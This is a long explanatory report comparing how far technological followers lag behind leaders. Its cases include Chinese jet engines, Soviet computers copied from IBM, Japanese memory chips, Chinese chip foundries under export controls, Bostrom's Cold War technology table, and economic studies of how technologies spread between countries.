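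The Chinese government also gave priority to nuclear weapons and missiles. Over 20 years it spent 150 million yuan on developing the WP-6, the engine of its main fighter. Cheung and colleagues estimate that this was 5% of the cost of a comparable Western programme. The break with Moscow in 1960 cut short the training of a generation of engineers, and the Cultural Revolution later disrupted the aviation industry. China's experience with the Spey is therefore good evidence that a licence is not enough, but it is a poor guide to how long a well-funded, well-run effort would have taken.

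China also had trouble with engines other than the Spey. Holderness and colleagues estimate that Chinese jet engines have historically been roughly 30 years behind Western ones, and report that Chinese engines last at best a quarter as long.

### Why turbine blades are hard to copy

Gas entered the Derwent's turbine at about 850°C. In China's newest fighter engine, the WS-15, it enters at nearly 1,600°C, which is above the melting point of the nickel alloys used for turbine blades. The blades also spin thousands of times a minute, which puts each one under a huge load while it is hot enough to stretch.

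Manufacturers combine several methods to keep the blades intact. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperature it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. So the foundry grows each blade as a single crystal. It pours molten alloy into a ceramic mould and draws the mould slowly out of the furnace, so the metal solidifies from one end. A narrow spiral passage at that end lets only one crystal grow into the blade. A ceramic core inside the mould leaves channels for cooling air, which escapes through tiny holes in the blade's surface. The manufacturer then adds a thin ceramic coating that keeps some of the heat out of the metal.

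A rival with a stolen blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but will find it much harder to work out how fast the foundry drew the mould from the furnace, or which of many small adjustments keep the reject rate down. In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli says that mistakes such as impurities in the casting and small variations in the diameter of the cooling holes can wreck an engine. Stolen designs may also be out of date or omit the production procedures. Chinese agents have tried to fill these gaps. One intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, targeted experts at Western aerospace companies, partly to get them to speak to Chinese engineers. Holderness and colleagues conclude that China had not managed to build a fully domestic engine industry from such information.

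Machine tools are another bottleneck. Chinese aerospace firms still imported the most complex ones, which cut a part along five or seven axes, from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy. Laboratory successes don't remove these obstacles, because an air force needs thousands of equally good parts. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) mentions a Chinese report of one such success, a disc and its blades laser-printed as a single piece of titanium.

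These difficulties affect durability more than thrust. Designers can get more thrust by running an engine hotter, but its blades then wear out sooner. A follower can therefore match the thrust of the leader's engines years before it can match their service life. If the follower's engines last a quarter as long, it needs about four times as many for the same flying hours.

### The WS-15 in 2026

After its trouble with the Spey, China bought engines from Russia, with deliveries of one type rising from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. It also developed the WS-10, which drew on technology from Russian Su-27 fighters. By 2024, all of China's main front-line combat aircraft types used domestic engines, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China's J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* (2024). But Narayanan's *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (2024) reported that China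 still relied heavily on Russian engines. TWZ may have been describing new aircraft and Narayanan the whole fleet.

China began work on the WS-15 engine in the 1990s for what became the J-20 stealth fighter. The J-20 entered service in 2017 with less powerful engines because the WS-15 was not ready. A J-20 reportedly flew with one WS-15 in 2022 and with two in 2023. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) dates the start of serial production to 2023. In January 2026 the manufacturer released a picture of an improved J-20A with what appeared to be WS-15s. The aircraft was in yellow primer, which usually means a production aircraft.

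| | WS-15 | F119 (American F-22) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust with afterburner | 161–180 kilonewtons | more than 156 kilonewtons |
| Nozzle | appears fixed | swivels up to 20 degrees |
| Fighter in service | J-20A, 2025 | F-22, 2005 |

China has therefore roughly matched the thrust of an American engine, the F119, about 20 years later. The 2025 date for the J-20A comes from National Security Journal, a commentary site, and the first aircraft in service may not have had the new engine. The F119 is also no longer the most powerful American fighter engine, because the F-35's engine, in service since 2015, produces about 190 kilonewtons.

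The durability of Chinese engines is much less clear. Army Recognition and TWZ both treat the time between overhauls as an open question, and Narayanan blamed poor reliability for most of China's difficulty in getting military engines into production. If Chinese engines still last a quarter as long as Western ones, the gap that matters most to an air force in peacetime is still large. That gap might matter less in a short war, as the MiG-15 suggests.

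### Has imitation become harder?

Gilli and Gilli think the contrast between the Soviet and Chinese experiences reflects a general change. They argue that a follower gains from copying only if it can easily acquire the industrial base to use foreign designs, and if the leader's know-how spreads easily. Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. They report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Its software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

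Every part may interfere with others, so problems can grow faster than the number of parts. There are about 45,000 pairs among 300 parts and 45 billion among 300,000. These counts overstate the difficulty, because engineers divide an aircraft into systems so that most pairs never interact. But someone still has to know which pairs do interact, and that knowledge is spread across thousands of people.

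Their main historical contrast is with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that entered service in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909, less than three years later. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, the British minister for the navy warned in 1909 that by 1911 Britain might have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13.

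But the naval race was unusually easy to join. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new ship made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, so Britain lost much of its advantage. Germany was also already a leading industrial country, whereas China in the 1990s was poor. Gilli and Gilli answer that China had advantages Germany lacked, including huge foreign investment and cyber espionage. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of China's difficulty came from the complexity of the technology and how much from its weak starting point.

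The Soviet Union is a better test of the complexity argument because it was the follower in both periods. It copied the Nene in under three years, but Mauro Gilli told Gady that by the 1970s the Soviet approach could no longer keep up with American technology. This fits the argument, although the Soviet economy was also slowing by then.

The WS-15 supports part of the thesis. China took about 30 years to get from the start of development to serial production, while the F119 took a little over 20 from the first contracts to service, so China was no quicker despite being the follower. But in 2019 Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, despite more than $20 billion of investment in a decade, and that critics put too much weight on political will. Serial production of the WS-15 began four years later. Narayanan credits much of the recent progress to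 a national engine plan and a reorganisation of the industry in 2016, which suggests that political will and money do matter, though they take a long time to produce results.

China has caught up faster in other technologies. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22, while its intended engine took about 20. Gilli and Gilli would object that the two aircraft are not equal, and they argue in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat) that tiny defects can ruin a stealth design. China seems to have taken about 15 years to catch up in ships' gas turbines, which use similar but less complex technology. It has also done well in missiles, whose engines need to work only once. The pattern fits the idea that durability is the hardest thing to copy, though it is unclear how much the shorter engine life helped, because missiles also had political priority for decades.

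Know-how spreads quickly among companies that already make good engines. The National Academies found in the early 1990s that much of it spread through the aircraft industry by way of products, patents, licences and publications, and that no firm could keep a lead in one area indefinitely. If the WS-15 proves durable, Chinese manufacturers may have joined that group, and their next engine could be much less than 20 years behind.

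## Computing: the Soviet Union, Japan and China against the American lead

The Soviet Union had a working electronic computer in 1951, about a year after the first comparable American machines. By 1985 the CIA thought the Soviet Union was three to more than ten years behind, depending on the type of equipment. Japan also started behind the United States, but its firms overtook American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s. China's leading chipmaker was roughly five years behind Taiwan's in 2025.

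### Soviet machines of the 1950s and 1960s

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so users can give it a new task without rewiring it. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the start of work on the first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM, to 1948. The MESM was running in 1951, after Britain's EDSAC in 1949 and the American SEAC and BINAC in 1950. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. By then it had also built the large BESM-1, which came before the first American supercomputer, the NORC, but was less powerful.

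Soviet engineers learned what they needed from the West mainly by reading its technical literature. That was nearly enough to keep up while laboratories built computers one at a time as scientific instruments.

The Soviet Union fell behind once American companies began selling computers to ordinary businesses. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The most important Soviet model, the M-20, still used vacuum tubes, and a transistorised version did not appear until late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two versions combined in about 15 years. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the American firms that already sold cash registers and punched-card machines to offices, so its designers had few customers asking for better printers, larger memories or simpler programming languages. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better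 computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them, and that it must have chosen not to.

The best Soviet computer of the 1960s was the BESM-6. Its design was complete in 1965, and serial production began in 1968. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other mass-produced Soviet computer. Goodman rates it level with the CDC 3600, an American machine of the early 1960s, and far below the CDC 6600, released in 1964. The 6600 could do up to three million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second, compared with about 0.4 million for the BESM-6. The BESM-6 therefore entered serial production around five years after the American machine it matched, and four years after one that was several times faster. Its slow memory and unreliable tape drives and printers widened the gap in practice.

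### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers whose larger models could run any program written for the smaller ones, so a growing business could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its software. IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union started producing its own family of mutually compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, at about the same time, but they were hard to program and probably fewer than 1,000 were sold.

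The Soviet government decided to copy IBM instead, though exactly when is unclear. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, notes that the official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European allies, but that a senior member of the Academy of Sciences had leaked it at least five years earlier. The first public statement about the new computer family, called the Unified System (ES) or Ryad, came in December 1967, and at first it sounded like a purely Soviet project.

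Production of the first Ryad computers began in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. By then the programme was at least three years behind schedule, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. Copying took between three and eight years, depending on when the decision to copy is dated. Goodman concludes that it took about as long as IBM took to create the original.

The Soviet bloc copied IBM's System/360 mainly for its software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for the System/360, and these could run on Soviet-bloc machines that used the same instructions. The United States could not effectively stop this, because thousands of IBM customers around the world had the programs and manuals. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) judged that IBM's technical documents,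 some public and some proprietary, had helped the designers more than captured or purchased machines had.

Davis and Goodman's *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) calls the Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because the copies had different circuits and their parts were not interchangeable with IBM's. The copies varied in quality. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system and its programs without trouble, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on a small Soviet model, the ES-1020, failed.

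### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the most detailed public estimates of the Soviet lag, based on when customers first received equivalent American and Soviet civilian products.

| Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes (Ryad) | 7–8 |
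| Magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |

The supercomputer figure is a minimum because the first American supercomputer reached a customer in 1976 and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. These dates somewhat understate the Soviet lag, since a first delivery might be one of very few. The CIA thought that counting quantity, quality and value for money would add about four years to the mainframe lag.

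Other estimates from the period were similar but vaguer. *Time* reported a lag of three to ten years when the American government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union. In December 1988 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, put the lag at about five to ten years in many computer technologies (Reppert 1988, *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports*). A declassified 1983 intelligence estimate put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing (CIA, *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*).

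The Soviet lag clearly grew between 1951 and the early 1970s, from about one year to about seven. It then seems to have levelled off, at least for mainframes, although the evidence is mixed and the lag is often said to have kept growing. The second Ryad family, which copied IBM's System/370, also arrived seven to eight years after the original. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the Soviet bloc's computers in the late 1980s would be comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of 15 years or more. That looks too pessimistic for the newest Soviet models, but it may have been about right for many of the machines in use.

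Even a constant lag was expensive because computers improved so quickly. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), workstation computing power cost $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 and less than $750 in 1990. At that rate, a buyer five years behind pays about 13 times as much for the same computing power, and a buyer ten years behind pays almost 180 times as much. Workstations improved faster than most other computers, so the multiples for mainframes would be smaller, but a seven-year lag would still matter far more in computing than it did in jet engines.

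### Why copying did not close the gap

IBM introduced the System/370 in 1970–71, before the first Ryad was ready, so the Soviet bloc's new computers were a generation old when they appeared. A rival that copies cannot start until the leader has produced something to copy, so it stays about one development period behind unless it works much faster than the leader did. The Soviet bloc took as long to develop its computers as IBM had, and it began copying the System/370 only after the first Ryad models were working.

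Manufacturing was a bigger problem than design. The lags in the table are shortest for chips, but they are based on when each type of chip first became available. Computer factories needed large quantities of reliable chips, so weak components could still hold back Soviet computers. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output also made manufacturing harder to improve, since American manufacturers found faults in their processes by making very large numbers of chips and seeing which steps caused the most rejects.

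Buying a factory did not necessarily help. A Japanese company built one in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires, and handed it over in December 1976. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its capacity, apparently because Soviet metals were not pure enough. The Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

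Soviet factories also had little reason to care whether anyone could use their computers, because their most important target was the number of processors they produced. They neglected disks, printers, installation and repairs. A repair that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. At one agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, an ES-1020 spent three years in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating and worked three hours a day instead of the planned 15. In 1979 Goodman thought the Soviet Union was already making more computers than it could support. This system deprived designers of the demanding customers who pushed American firms to improve.

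Export controls probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much. The United States and its allies coordinated them through a committee called CoCom, which restricted sales of advanced computers and of equipment for making them. The Soviet Union could still smuggle in whole IBM systems, so controls on finished computers did little to hide their designs. Controls on manufacturing equipment had a better chance of working. The CIA thought a complete factory or detailed production know-how would let the Soviet Union narrow a particular gap, at least temporarily. The National Academies panel saw little point in controlling personal computers, which sold in the millions, but noted that denying a country manufacturing equipment limits its ability to build its own production facilities.

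By the late 1980s Soviet officials were fairly open about their country's lag in computing. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the lag from growing.

The Soviet Union was already several years behind when it decided to copy IBM's computers, and the Ural-10 does not suggest that its own designs were about to catch up. Some people still blame the decision for ruining a promising industry. It did tie Soviet designers to IBM's plans, and few of them had much chance to try anything original on a large scale. But Japanese firms copied the same computers, and Goodman considered them the most successful of all the companies and countries that tried. The Japanese firms had good components and had to win customers from IBM, so the conditions in the Soviet bloc look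 like more of a handicap than copying itself.

### Japan's lead in memory chips

Japan's strongest challenge was in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. The American company Intel brought out the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970, and American firms still had about 70% of the world market in 1978. Japanese firms took the lead in less than a decade, and by 1986 they had about 75% of the market and American firms about 20%. These shares leave out the chips that IBM made for its own computers, so they understate how much memory the United States could produce.

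Each new generation of DRAM stored four times as much as the last and arrived about every three years. Japanese companies were behind in the early generations, roughly level at 64 kilobits around 1980, and ahead at 256 kilobits and one megabit. These frequent changes helped them, because every firm had to build new production lines each time and experience with the old chip was less useful. Japanese firms could also borrow cheaply and kept investing when prices fell. From 1976 to 1980, the Japanese government helped pay for a joint research programme on chip manufacture. Japanese chips were also more reliable than American ones, as Hewlett-Packard, a large American customer, announced in 1980.

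Intel gave up DRAM in 1985, and most other American producers had left by the following year. In September 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed a five-year agreement under which Japan would stop its firms from selling chips below cost abroad. In a side letter, Japan also recognised an American expectation that foreign firms would win 20% of the Japanese market, about twice their share at the time. The United States decided Japan was not keeping its promises, and in 1987 put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign firms reached the 20% share at the end of 1992.

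The agreement did not bring back the American memory industry. It raised DRAM prices, which hurt American computer makers, and much of the extra profit went to the Japanese firms that still made most of the chips. Higher prices also made it easier for South Korean companies to enter the market, and Samsung became the largest DRAM producer in 1992. Elpida, the last big Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

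American firms did much better in microprocessors, where a good design was worth more and was harder to replace. A computer maker could swap one company's memory chip for another's, but software for the IBM personal computer needed Intel's type of processor. Intel had licensed its earlier chips to other manufacturers, but from 1985 it refused to license its new 386 processor to most of them, and by 1992 it was the largest chip company in the world. American firms as a group fell behind Japanese firms in total chip sales in 1986 and passed them again in 1993. In 1991 the National Academies panel still ranked the United States first in designing and integrating computer systems, but thought it had lost its lead in network products.

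The United States permanently lost its lead in memory chips but regained its overall lead in chips by selling more of other types. The trade agreement may have helped by opening the Japanese market a little, but the rise of the personal computer seems to have mattered more.

### China and the leading foundries

Many American companies now design chips without making them. They rely on foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs, and the most advanced foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Its main Chinese rival is SMIC, which was founded in 2000. The table gives the approximate year each firm began producing each generation of chips. The generations are named in nanometres, which once described the size of features on the chip, but the names are now little more than labels.

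| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–2023 | 3–5 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2025 | about 5 |

The 7 nm entry is a range because SMIC was shipping a simple bitcoin-mining chip by 2021 but a much more complicated phone processor, for Huawei, only in 2023. The last row understates the company's lag, because SMIC's 2025 process fit fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC's 5 nm process. The dates also leave out cost and the share of chips that work, and SMIC probably does worse on both.

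SMIC's largest obstacle is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. In an EUV machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. Only the Dutch company ASML has sold EUV machines to chipmakers, and TSMC has used them in mass production since 2019.

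The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. SMIC therefore prints its finest layers with deep-ultraviolet machines in several passes, each of which adds part of the pattern. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, and the difficulty grows with each generation. The United States restricted sales of American equipment to SMIC in 2020 and tightened its rules in October 2022. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands also limited exports of some advanced deep-ultraviolet machines.

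The dates so far do not clearly show a large effect from the controls. SMIC was four years behind at 28 and 14 nm, before most of the controls, and has been about five years behind since. However, SMIC bought many of its machines before the rules tightened. TSMC started producing 2 nm chips in late 2025, and if SMIC takes much longer than five years to follow, that will be clearer evidence of an effect. A Chinese prototype was reportedly generating EUV light in 2025 but had not yet made a working chip. ASML took well over a decade to go from its first prototype to mass production, though a follower that hires experienced engineers might be quicker.

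SMIC's lag is about as long as the Soviet lag in microprocessors in 1985, but it puts China at less of a disadvantage. TSMC says each of its last two chip generations cut power use by about 25–30% at the same speed, so together they roughly halved it. In the late 1980s, by contrast, five years of progress cut the price of a workstation's computing power by a factor of 13. China also has a huge electronics industry and many demanding customers, which the Soviet Union lacked. The lag matters most where electricity use and the number of chips are the main constraints, as in AI data centres.

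### Renewing a lead, or losing it to an ally

An early start did little to protect a lead in any of these contests. Experience with the 16-kilobit memory chip did not keep American firms ahead at 256 kilobits, and IBM stayed ahead of the Soviet Union because it had replaced the System/360 before the Soviet copies arrived. Computing products go out of date in a few years, so the leader has to win again with each generation. Profits and customers from the previous generation help, but Japan's success in memory shows they may not be enough.

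A leader can also lose ground to its allies while its main rival stays behind. American companies dominated lithography in the 1970s but lost most of the market to Japan's Nikon and Canon in the 1980s. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel later did much of the early research on EUV, but ASML turned it into a product. Intel fell behind TSMC in manufacturing in the late 2010s. The United States still has some control over these technologies, because ASML's machines contain American parts and TSMC depends on American customers and equipment. But it needs other governments to help keep the technologies from China, and a war over Taiwan could cut off its own supply of chips.

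These three cases are a small sample, and they are not independent, because the United States led in each and Japanese firms appear in all of them. Japan had private competition, open access to American technology and a large export market, while the Soviet Union had none of these, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered most. Until about 2020, China had most of these advantages and was still four years behind, which is some evidence that access and competition are not enough on their own.

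## Tables and datasets of lags across many technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union developed, and concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Economists who study the spread of technology have found that countries adopt a new technology about 45 years after its invention, on average. Both figures are reasonable, but Bostrom's measures the gap between two rivals, while the economists' measures the time from a technology's invention to its adoption in each country.

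### Six Cold War technologies

Bostrom chose technologies that the superpowers thought important for military or symbolic reasons, such as the MIRV, a missile with several warheads that can hit separate targets. The table gives his estimates of the gap between the first country and the second. The last two columns use his dates to show how long the third country and China took.

| Technology | First country | Gap to second (months) | Gap to third (years) | China's lag (years) |
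|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 | 7 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 | 5 | 15 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 | 42 | 42 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | 60 | 9 | 37 |

The gaps between the superpowers have a mean of about 26 months and a median of 20. Three of the gaps are four months or less and the other three are at least three years, so the median is very sensitive to definitions. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, the year of the layer cake, but his 36-month gap runs to the two-stage test of 1955. If the layer cake counts, the gap is nine months and the median falls to 6.5 months, while the mean falls only to 21 months.

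Two other entries are just as debatable. Bostrom dates intercontinental missiles by deployment, which puts the United States four months ahead, but the Soviet Union was 15 months ahead in successful tests. For human spaceflight, he counts a one-month gap between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth and Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which did not reach orbit. John Glenn, the first American to orbit, flew ten months after Gagarin. Depending on these three choices, the median lag ranges from 6.5 to 25.5 months and the mean from 21 to 29. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps are somewhat arbitrary.

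The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the three shortest gaps come from more or less a single contest in rocketry. The missile that the Soviet Union tested in 1957 also launched the first satellite, and a later version carried Gagarin. If those three gaps count as one gap of three months, the median of the remaining four is about three and a half years.

Even equally good rivals would finish at different times, because one of them will have better luck. Suppose each project's finishing date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years. With two projects, the winner finishes about 2.3 years ahead on average. The average gap between first and second is about 1.1 years with ten projects and 0.7 years with a hundred. Bostrom makes the same point in general terms, and thinks there are usually only a few serious competitors for a given technology. A lead of a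 year or two is therefore weak evidence that the leader is better at the technology.

### Silk, porcelain and stealth

Some older monopolies lasted far longer. Archaeological finds suggest that China was making silk by about 3000 BC, though a genetic study dates the silkworm's domestication to about 900 years later. Revealing the technique or exporting silkworm eggs carried the death penalty. The Romans paid high prices for silk cloth and never learned to make it. According to one story, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 seized some eggs and four Chinese girls, and forced the girls to teach the craft. Bostrom suspects the story is too good to be true, but if the date is roughly right, the monopoly lasted at least 2,400 years.

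Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans learned how only in the eighteenth century. China therefore led Europe by more than a thousand years, but Korean and Japanese potters also made porcelain well before Europeans did, so China did not have a monopoly for all of that time.

Neither case is much of a guide to modern leads, because few foreigners could visit a Chinese workshop and news travelled slowly. Bostrom thinks gaps have narrowed over the long run, since farming took thousands of years to spread around the world, industry took hundreds, and information technology took decades.

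*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a thesis by an American air force officer, examines how long military advantages last, using early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft as cases. It compares the political situation, the countries' scientific and industrial resources, their secrecy, and how well they integrated each technology into their forces. Radar gave a short advantage and stealth a long one.

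By 1940 Britain had connected its radar stations by telephone to control rooms that sent fighters to meet each raid, and this helped it more than better equipment would have. Germany had seemed better placed to lead in radar. Heinrich Hertz had discovered there in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and Christian Hülsmeyer had demonstrated a simple detector on the Rhine in 1904.

The American lead in stealth lasted much longer. The F-117 entered service in 1983, and no other country had a stealth fighter in service until China's J-20 in 2017, 34 years later. But the Soviet Union, which stealth aircraft were meant to fight, collapsed in 1991, and the United States used them mainly against much weaker opponents, starting with Iraq. The lead probably lasted so long in large part because the United States had no rich rival for much of the period. Brow points out that an advantage over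 a poor country is easier to keep than one over a near equal. Three cases are too few to show which of the four explanations matters most.

The thesis draws on Horowitz's argument that adopting a military innovation requires both money and organisational change. Innovations that require little of either spread quickly, while those that require a lot lead some rivals to look for another way to restore the balance. Horowitz expects most of the spread to start after a major public demonstration, such as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

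A technology that costs a lot may require little reorganisation to use, and vice versa. An atomic bomb was enormously expensive, but an air force that already had heavy bombers could use one without much reorganisation. Early-warning radar was far cheaper but of little use without a new system of air defence. Counting which countries had the equipment would therefore make a lead in radar look shorter than it was.

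### The average country

Economists have much larger samples. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, through 166 countries over two centuries, and is the source of the average lag of 45 years.

For most countries, nobody recorded when each technology arrived, so researchers inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, the logarithm of use includes a term proportional to ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. This term adds growth proportional to 1/(t − T), which is ten times as fast five years after adoption as 50 years after. If use is still rising steeply after allowing for income and the general trend, the technology probably arrived recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina,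 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the same paper, had enough data for about half of the possible pairs of country and technology. For nearly a third of those pairs, the estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention, so the two economists discarded them. The remaining lags had a mean of 47 years and a median of 35, because a few old technologies took more than a century to spread. The table shows lags, in years from the invention, for the 11 technologies that have estimates for the United States, Britain and Japan.

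| Technology | Invented | Average country | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 42 | 113 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 106 | 65 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 35 | 16 | 39 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 14 | 25 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 26 |
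| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

At least one of these numbers is plainly wrong. A lag of 106 years would mean that Britain adopted passenger railways in 1931, but the first public steam railway opened there in 1825. The method assumes that use follows the same basic curve everywhere as in the United States, which works badly for passenger railways because Americans largely stopped using them. The averages are more trustworthy than the figures for single countries.

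Newer technologies spread faster. If one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag between invention and arrival in the average country was 4.3 years shorter. This trend can't continue forever, because extending the table's figures in a straight line gives a lag of zero soon after 2000.

Part of the recent acceleration is probably an artefact of the data, which ended in 2003. Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of figures for each country, so they had to leave out countries whose internet figures began after about 1993. That made it almost impossible to find an internet lag of much more than ten years, and the longest estimates were about 11. For mobile phones, the ceiling and the longest estimates were both about 20 years. But lags fell at nearly the same rate for technologies invented before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less, so most of the long-run trend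 is probably real.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The averages ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to two for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Clean energy did not fit the pattern of shorter lags for newer technologies, with lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. These lags are counted from the first silicon solar cell in 1954 and a General Motors prototype in 1973, when the products were too expensive or too limited for almost anyone to want. Much of the delay was the time the technologies took to become useful, during which no country held a lead.

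Some countries consistently adopt new technologies quickly. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' adoption rankings were very similar from one technology to the next. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on education, the type of government, openness to trade, and whether a country already had the preceding technology. A rival that has already caught up several times is therefore likely to be much faster than average the next time.

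### Arrival and intensity of use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and separates when each technology arrived from how intensively people then used it. On a graph of use over time, later adoption shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use lowers it. The average adoption lag was 42 years. Once a technology had arrived, countries outside a group of rich "Western" countries (including Japan) used it about 47% as intensively as that group did.

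Adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival dates converged. But the gap in how intensively they used technologies was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Fink and colleagues' estimates show the same pattern. Developing economies used mechanised spindles about 86% as intensively as advanced ones, but the internet only about 44% and cars about 24%.

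Differences in when countries adopted technologies and how intensively they used them help explain why incomes diverged while technology was spreading everywhere. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology can account for about three quarters of this increase. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

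Comin and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found that gaps in the use of a typical technology closed by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Both findings can hold if poorer countries gradually catch up in each technology as it ages, but newer technologies keep arriving with larger gaps in use. A country could then be catching up in every technology it has without getting closer to the leader overall.

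Fink and colleagues find that the gap in intensity has narrowed for mobile networks introduced since 1990. But their figures for these networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, so the figures are useful evidence that a network has arrived but weak evidence of how much people use it.

### Why two years and 45 years do not conflict

Most of the difference comes from which country is following. Bostrom's gaps measure how far behind the nearest rival was, and that rival was a superpower already working on most of the same technologies and treating them as urgent. Later followers lagged much further behind, even for the same six technologies. The third country was a median of 8.5 years behind the first, and China was a median of 17 years behind. Two countries had sent a person into space by the end of 1961, but the third did not do so until 2003.

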